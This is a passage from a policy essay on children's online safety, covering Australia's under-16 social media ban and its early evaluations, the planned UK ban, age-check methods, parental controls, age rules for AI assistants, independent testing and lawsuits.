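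An engineer who sets the weights in a feed's ranking score faces this difficulty. Suppose that giving more weight to friends' posts makes some 14-year-olds feel closer to their classmates, keeps others up until one in the morning, and has no effect on most. She cannot tell from the phrase "best interests" how to compare the first two effects, or how to account for the unaffected majority.

By contrast, a specific rule, such as one requiring autoplay to be off by default, is easy for engineers to follow and quick for regulators to check. But companies can obey it and achieve the same effect another way, for instance by showing the top of the next clip before the current one ends. A general standard would cover both designs. The UK code combines the two approaches, with a general best-interests standard first and more specific standards below it.

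The general standard becomes more useful if companies have to turn it into a measurable target. A video service might decide that no change to its ranking should increase the share of 13- to 15-year-olds still watching after midnight, and publish its reasons. Engineers would then know what to aim for, and outsiders could dispute whether the target was the right one. Companies could set such targets in the UK code's impact assessments. This would be harder in California, where courts have blocked the design code's impact assessment duty on free-speech grounds. The risk assessments in Adam's Law may face a similar challenge, although they cover a shorter list of severe harms.

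### Whether a default respects choice

The UK government makes two arguments for its planned defaults, and they are in tension. It says that defaults respect the independence of 16- and 17-year-olds because they can change the settings, and that defaults will work because hardly anyone does. If almost everyone keeps a setting, they may agree with it or may never have thought about it.

Ofcom's experiment with children helps to distinguish between these explanations. When researchers preselected nothing, 51% chose not to see harmful content. When they preselected that option, 69% kept it. Assuming that the default discouraged nobody from choosing the protective setting, about half the children would have chosen it anyway, and the default changed the choice of another 18%. It seems to have overridden few firm wishes, since children who cared could change the setting and 31% did.

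It is doubtful that the 18% had a wish that could be overridden, since many of them probably had no preference or only a weak one. Every product needs some default settings, and companies now usually switch on autoplay and personalisation, which few users choose either. A default chosen for a teenager's benefit is easier to defend than one chosen to increase watch time, provided she can find and understand the switch.

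Teenagers' understanding of the settings may be the weaker point. In Ofcom's larger experiment, 45% of the 16- and 17-year-olds who left their settings alone could correctly say what the settings did, compared with 55% of those who changed one. Ofcom also says about two-thirds of every age group understood the settings, which does not fit those figures. A teenager who keeps a setting without knowing what it does has not meaningfully agreed to it.

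A 16-year-old who joins a service can't compare a personalised feed with an ordinary one until she has used both. Companies could let her try each for a few weeks, then ask which she wants, with neither option preselected. Her answer would partly reflect what the two feeds had shown her, but it would be better evidence of her wishes than a setting she had never opened.

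## Minimum ages, parental controls and outside checks

Letting a 16-year-old compare two feeds assumes that she is allowed to join the service. People disagree about who should decide whether younger users can join. Some want the law to set one minimum age for everyone, while others would let parents decide for each child.

### The case for a minimum age

Even on a well-designed service, a 13-year-old has to decide every evening when to stop, and app timers are easy to override. With a minimum age, she doesn't have to resist a company whose staff work to keep her on the service, and her parents don't have to argue with her about it every night.

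A minimum age could also solve a problem that no single family can. Suppose that s is the share of a girl's classmates who use a service, and that her evenings have these invented values:

value if she joins = 1 + 3s

value if she stays off = 6 − 4s

If everyone else has joined, joining gives her 4 and staying off gives her 2, so she joins, and her classmates join for the same reason. But each student would have 6 if nobody had joined. She sincerely wants to join while also sincerely wishing that the whole class had stayed off.

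In this example, joining is the better choice whenever more than five-sevenths of the class, about 71%, have already joined. A ban that cut the share from 86% to 82% would leave every pupil with a reason to join, while one that cut it below 71% could almost sustain itself, because staying off would then be the better choice. A half-enforced ban may therefore bring much less than half the benefit.

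Some families feel this pressure. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, includes a survey from just before the country's ban. In the survey, 43% of children aged 10 to 15 thought that those without social media were missing out, and 23% of parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed, despite their own concerns.

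### Objections to a single age

Under a ban that ends at 16, a girl may get her first feed with no practice at managing one. Renee Jones, whose son Noah was one of two teenagers originally named in a court challenge to the Australian ban, told reporters that she was "fiercely afraid" of social media's problems but wanted him to learn to recognise the dangers himself, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

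Supporters can answer that self-control keeps growing through the teens, so a 16-year-old should cope better than a 12-year-old. Several of the long-term studies also found the largest risks at about 11 to 13. However, many children open their first account at those ages, and nobody has separated the effects of being 12 from those of being new to social media. A ban avoids the danger if it comes from being 12, but only postpones it if it comes from the first year of use.

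A single minimum age also does not reflect how much children differ in self-control and in how far they rely on online friends. When the eSafety Commissioner asked what the right age for an account was, children's answers averaged 13.6 and parents' answers for their own child averaged 15.2, so any legal age will seem wrong to many families.

A company can't identify the children on its service without also checking adults, so everyone gives up some privacy for a rule that applies to a minority.

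### The case for letting parents decide

Parents can adapt rules to each child and to changes in her life, which a law can't do. They can notice that one daughter sleeps badly after an evening on her phone while her sister puts it down at nine. They can allow a messaging app in September because a daughter has changed schools, tighten the rules before her exams and relax them in the summer. They can also explain their reasons to her, as Schapiro thinks they should.

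Families also want different things. One may use a video service mainly to hear sermons in a grandparent's language, while another wants no screens before 15. If neither choice does serious harm, the government has little reason to favor one. About two-thirds of Australian parents supported the ban before and after it began, but around half worried that it would not work well for every child, including their own.

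This approach depends on parents knowing what their children do. In the Australian survey before the ban, 23% of parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks were unaware of it. Some parents are ill, work nights or don't understand the settings. A rule that relies on parents therefore gives the least protection to children who get little attention at home.

Parental controls can harm children who need privacy from their parents. A father who hits his son could use a monitoring app to find out whom the boy has told. The 15-year-old with devout parents would have no private way to ask about her attraction to girls. Even attentive parents struggle to help the class whose students would all prefer that everyone stay off, because each family controls only its own child.

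Legal minimum ages and parental controls suit different decisions. Children's choices to join a social network affect their classmates, which is a reason to regulate them by law. Whether a 14-year-old may ask an assistant for help with algebra after dinner affects few people outside her home, so her parents are better placed to decide.

### Australia's ban after three months

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required some social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator expected the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties. The law applies to accounts, so children may still watch videos without logging in.

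The eSafety Commissioner is evaluating the ban with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Researchers surveyed families in November and December 2025 and went back to some of them in March and April 2026. The results cover 803 children aged 10 to 15, each with one parent:

| Measure | Before the ban | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
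| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parent was unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Child thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Child used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

The fall in accounts may slightly understate the ban's effect, because the children were about four months older at the second survey and some would have opened their first account in that time without a ban. Still, about seven in ten of those who had an account before the ban kept at least one.

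Most children who still had an account had not needed an elaborate workaround to keep it. Children could give more than one reason for still having an account. Of those who did, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Fewer had help from a parent (10.9%) or used a VPN (7.4%), software that can make a user appear to be in another country.

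When asked how the ban had affected them, 65.4% of children said it had made no difference, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before it started, 43.8% had expected to be worse off. Sleep, self-esteem, distress, wellbeing and family conflict over technology did not measurably change. These results can't show whether keeping children off social media improves their wellbeing, because most of the children stayed on it.

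The drop in parents' awareness is more worrying. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have started hiding their use. One parent wrote that their child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Some parents may have assumed that the law had ended their children's use. Publicity before the ban may also have made parents unusually attentive at the first survey. If the drop is real, the ban has so far weakened some parents' supervision without much reducing the use they need to monitor.

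Beliefs about classmates changed more than behaviour did. This could be the start of the collective change supporters hope for, since a girl who thinks fewer of her friends are online has less reason to join them. But news coverage may have caused the change in belief, in which case it could fade once children see that their friends are still online.

### A second study and a dispute about its meaning

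*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller group that included older teenagers. The researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months into it. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The rise among teenagers the ban did not cover suggests that the ban may have slightly limited use among 14- and 15-year-olds.

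About two-thirds of participants had encountered an age check, including people who had only typed in an age. That may explain the apparent conflict with the regulator's finding that platforms had never asked half the account holders to complete one. A teenager may also have encountered a check on one platform but not on another.

Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, concluded from the Australian studies that a simple ban is ineffective. But the AVP Association, the age-check industry's trade body, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms barely switched the checks on, so nobody has properly tested the law. Its members sell age checks, but the regulator's figures support it on this point. Woodward is right about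 the ban as companies applied it in the months studied, though neither study shows what a well-enforced ban would do.

The Australian government has defended its social media ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Drinking ages can be useful even though some teenagers still get alcohol. But a shop can ask for identification at every sale, while a child can keep the same account for years if the platform never checks their age.

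The regulator surveyed families again in June and July and planned another round for November and December 2026, with a final one a year later. The three-month results are the latest it has published. The later surveys matter more because enforcement has become tougher since the spring.

### Enforcement and court challenges in Australia

*Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October the new limit was A$109.2 million and the regulator could also question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026). In November, ABC News still gave the old limit of A$49.5 million.

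Internal documents matter because compliance with the law depends on whether a company took reasonable steps. A survey can show that a 13-year-old kept her account, but only the company's records can show whether its software had already marked her as a probable child and whether a manager decided not to act. In October, the minister responsible said the regulator was using her new powers to prepare a case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The possible targets were Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

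Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law in early November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argued that the ban deprives young people of the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit raised both political expression and privacy, and said it did not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Noah Jones and another 15-year-old had originally joined the rights group's case but withdrew over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if it failed. As a result, no one the ban applies to was a party when the court heard the case. Noah has since turned 16 and is now allowed to hold an account.

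### The British ban

The UK government put its own ban before Parliament on 8 December 2026. From 26 May 2027, platforms would have to stop under-16s from holding accounts, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). Both Houses still have to approve the ban, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026).

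The ban would apply to services that let users view other users' content and that either have an infinite feed or combine persuasive features, such as public likes or a recommender, with prominent ways for users to interact. The government expects this to include Discord and Pinterest as well as most of the platforms on Australia's list. In the Australian survey, the share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8% after the ban on other platforms, which suggests why including it matters. Messaging, music and educational services would stay open to children.

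The British plan differs from Australia's in two ways that respond to the early results of Australia's ban. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that ministers want "highly effective age assurance", whereas Australia requires only reasonable steps. They also plan further rules, due by May 2027, to stop companies from offering features such as infinite feeds to people without accounts. In Australia, one child in five used restricted platforms without an account both before and after the ban, and a British law limited to accounts would miss children who do the same.

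The defaults planned for 16- and 17-year-olds should make the change at 16 less abrupt, but they can't replace the years of practice a teenager might have had with a supervised account from age 14.

Wellcome, a large British research charity, will fund independent studies that follow tens of thousands of teenagers to measure the ban's effect on mental health. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also plans to use surveys, data on time spent online, and police and health statistics on problems such as grooming and eating disorders. These sources can reveal harms that a survey alone would miss, but they aren't enough to show that the ban caused any change.

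### How age checks work

Age assurance is any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Companies mostly use four kinds:

- **Self-declaration:** the user types in a date of birth. This stops only honest children.
- **Documents and records:** the user shows a passport, or the company relies on something that only an adult should have, such as a credit card.
- **Face estimation:** software estimates age from a selfie, using patterns it has learned from photographs of people whose ages are known.
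- **Inference from behaviour:** software estimates age from how someone uses an account.

Many British adults may never notice that their age is being checked. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that an account open for more than 16 years, or one with a credit card attached, could be enough proof of age. But these methods check the account, not the person using it, so a 12-year-old using her mother's old account would pass. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 9% and 29% of adolescents, depending on the platform, had used someone else's account.

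Face estimation has a different weakness, because 15- and 16-year-olds look much alike. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six programs and reported an average error of 3.1 years on one large set of photographs, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. Newer programs may do better. To see what such errors mean, suppose that a program is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years:

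| Estimated age needed to pass | 14-year-olds who get in | 17-year-olds it turns away |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16% | 31% |
| 18 | 2% | 69% |

Requiring users to look well over 16 keeps out more 14-year-olds but turns away most 17-year-olds, who are old enough to join. A company can reduce this problem by accepting anyone who looks well over 16 and asking everyone else for a document. Most adults then don't have to show identification, but young-looking 16- and 17-year-olds do, and they are less likely than adults to own a passport or driving licence.

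Determined children can also retry a failed check. Platforms will catch more of them by limiting attempts, but then a 16-year-old whose first selfie fails has fewer chances to correct the mistake. Some 12% of the Australian children who kept accounts had got round a check in another way, such as with make-up or someone else's identification.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI decides who gets its teenage version of ChatGPT mainly by estimating users' ages. The company says its software bases the estimate on the age a user gives, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how use changes over time. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company.

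In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the software had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that error rate, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 users that included 100 minors, 12 minors would get the adult version. If the software also classified 5% of the adults as minors, 45 adults would get the teenage version and make up about a third of its 133 users.

An adult mistakenly given the teenage version soon notices that something is missing, complains and proves her age, but a 14-year-old given the adult version sees nothing wrong and has no reason to report it. A company that judged its age checks by complaints would hear mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers, and might loosen the checks when it should tighten them.

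Inferring users' ages also makes privacy harder to protect, because the company has to study how everyone behaves, even if it doesn't need their passports. A teenager whose family is in trouble may be mistaken for an adult because she asks about divorce, tax or insomnia at midnight. She would then lose protections when she needs them most.

### Anthropic's rule for Claude

Anthropic requires users of its assistant, Claude, to be 18 or over, and so avoids making a teenage version. Users confirm their age when they sign up. If someone says in a chat that they are under 18, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic can close it. The company has also worked on detecting less obvious signs that a user is a minor. Other businesses may build products for minors on its models if they add suitable safeguards.

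Anthropic's adults-only rule is clear, and it spares the company from deciding how much a 14-year-old's wishes should count. But some teenagers use Claude anyway. A 16-year-old who mentions her age may lose her account and her saved work, so she has a reason to hide it. If she hides it well, Claude will answer her as an adult, without any of the adjustments that a service for teenagers could make. The rule protects the young people it keeps out, but it may leave the others worse off than if Claude admitted teenagers and had good safeguards for them.

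A minimum age for assistants also has a weaker justification than one for social networks. A pupil who doesn't use Claude is unlikely to be cut off from her friends, so the rule doesn't solve the collective problem described above, except perhaps in schoolwork, where pupils may feel they have to use AI because others do. The evidence suggests that assistants can help or harm learning depending on their design, so a general ban would remove benefits, such as help with learning chemistry, along with the harms.

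### Who uses parental controls

Most parental controls have no effect until a parent sets them up, and few parents do. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country, or 2%, had accounts linked to a parent's. Those figures are nearly three years old, and publicity since then has probably raised them.

Controls that are on by default reach many more families. Instagram now puts teenagers into restricted accounts, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had kept the restrictions. The figure leaves out children who gave a false age, and it doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone better off. But it suggests that parents are much more useful when they must agree to remove a protection than when they must remember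 to add one.

There is little evidence about effects, since the UK pilot could not establish that a curfew improved sleep. Parents can also use their authority to help children avoid restrictions, as some Australian parents did with the ban.

Alerts could do more, because a parent who learns that her son has talked to a chatbot about suicide may be able to save his life. But they are hard to get right, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose that 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 20 of them are in serious danger in a given month. If the software detects 80% of those 20 and raises a false alarm for one in 200 of the others, parents would receive 16 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

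Most parents would accept several false alarms to catch one real crisis. But each false alarm may expose a teenager's private conversation, perhaps about a novel he was writing, and teach him to say less next time. Even a correct alert could put him in danger if it goes to a father who is the reason for his distress. Companies should therefore measure what happens after an alert, including whether the teenager got help and whether he kept talking to anyone, and not just count the alerts sent.

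### Independent testing

Companies publish results from their own safety tests, often as the share of answers that follow their rules. These results help outsiders compare one version of a model with the next. But the company picks the tests, so a high score may show only that it has fixed the problems it already knew about.

Outside testers can look for other problems, such as the fall in crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute found in ChatGPT. OpenAI objected to the timing of those tests. To address such objections, testers could publish their prompts and account settings, give the company time to respond, and then run the same prompts again to see whether it had fixed the problems.

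Independent testing works best for failures that appear within a conversation, such as a missing hotline or a sexual reply to a child. Test prompts can't show how a real teenager changes over a year. A tester may ask for a history paragraph forty times in an afternoon, but that doesn't show how a student is affected by losing practice at writing.

### Lawsuits over harm to minors

Courts can force companies to disclose documents and to pay people they have harmed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and awarded damages to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case the state had brought over children's safety. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that Meta also became the target of an Australian class action in October.

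American plaintiffs have focused on design partly because federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A claim about autoplay or notifications is more likely to succeed than one about a particular video, and it also directs attention to features that companies can change.

The Los Angeles verdict that a product harmed one person is compatible with the small average effects in the long-term studies. A jury can hear years of evidence about one girl's sleep, family and phone use, which is far more detail than a survey of 25,000 pupils can collect. But lawyers choose clients with strong cases, so a verdict about one of them doesn't establish how the product affects the average teenager.

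Lawsuits seem to change products. Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for minors after several lawsuits, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after it was sued over a 16-year-old's suicide. Both firms also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. A company that mainly fears lawsuits may choose whatever looks safest in court, such as refusing to discuss sex or sadness with any teenager.

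### What each check has achieved

The evidence is strongest for checks that aim at something specific:

| Check | What it has achieved | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age, loosely enforced | About a fifth fewer children with accounts in Australia | Any gain in wellbeing |
| Investigations and fines | Changes to privacy settings and adverts in the UK | Better feeds |
| Parental controls | Families in a pilot reported better sleep with a curfew | Benefits from alerts |
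| Independent tests | Found failures that companies had missed or not disclosed | Lasting repairs |
| Lawsuits | Companies changed products soon afterwards | That the changes helped young people |

Regulators have had the most success where they could see whether a company had complied. The British data regulator, for example, can open an app and check whether a child's location is public. To find out whether a recommender's ranking score has started to favour clips that keep 13-year-olds awake, auditors would need access to the score's weights, records of past experiments and results broken down by age.

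### Researchers' access to data

Most of what outsiders know about young users comes from asking them. Australia's regulator plans to add records from participants' phones, which will show time spent in each app more accurately than they can recall it. But phone records don't show what the feed displayed or left out.

Since October 2025, approved researchers in the European Union have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks such as harm to minors. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine shows that regulators will enforce access, but studies using the internal data will take time to appear.

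With teenagers' consent, researchers could use such data to test whether a girl who gave up the guitar lost interest before or after her feed stopped showing lessons. Researchers would have to protect unusually private records, and a parent's consent alone should not be enough for a 15-year-old's viewing history.

To learn how the British ban changes what teenagers care about, researchers need to survey them before it starts on 26 May 2027. A 13-year-old who loses her accounts that day may wait almost three years to get them back, while someone about to turn 16 will wait a few weeks, so the surveys need to cover teenagers of each age. The planned studies concentrate on mental health, but their surveys could also ask about interests and values.
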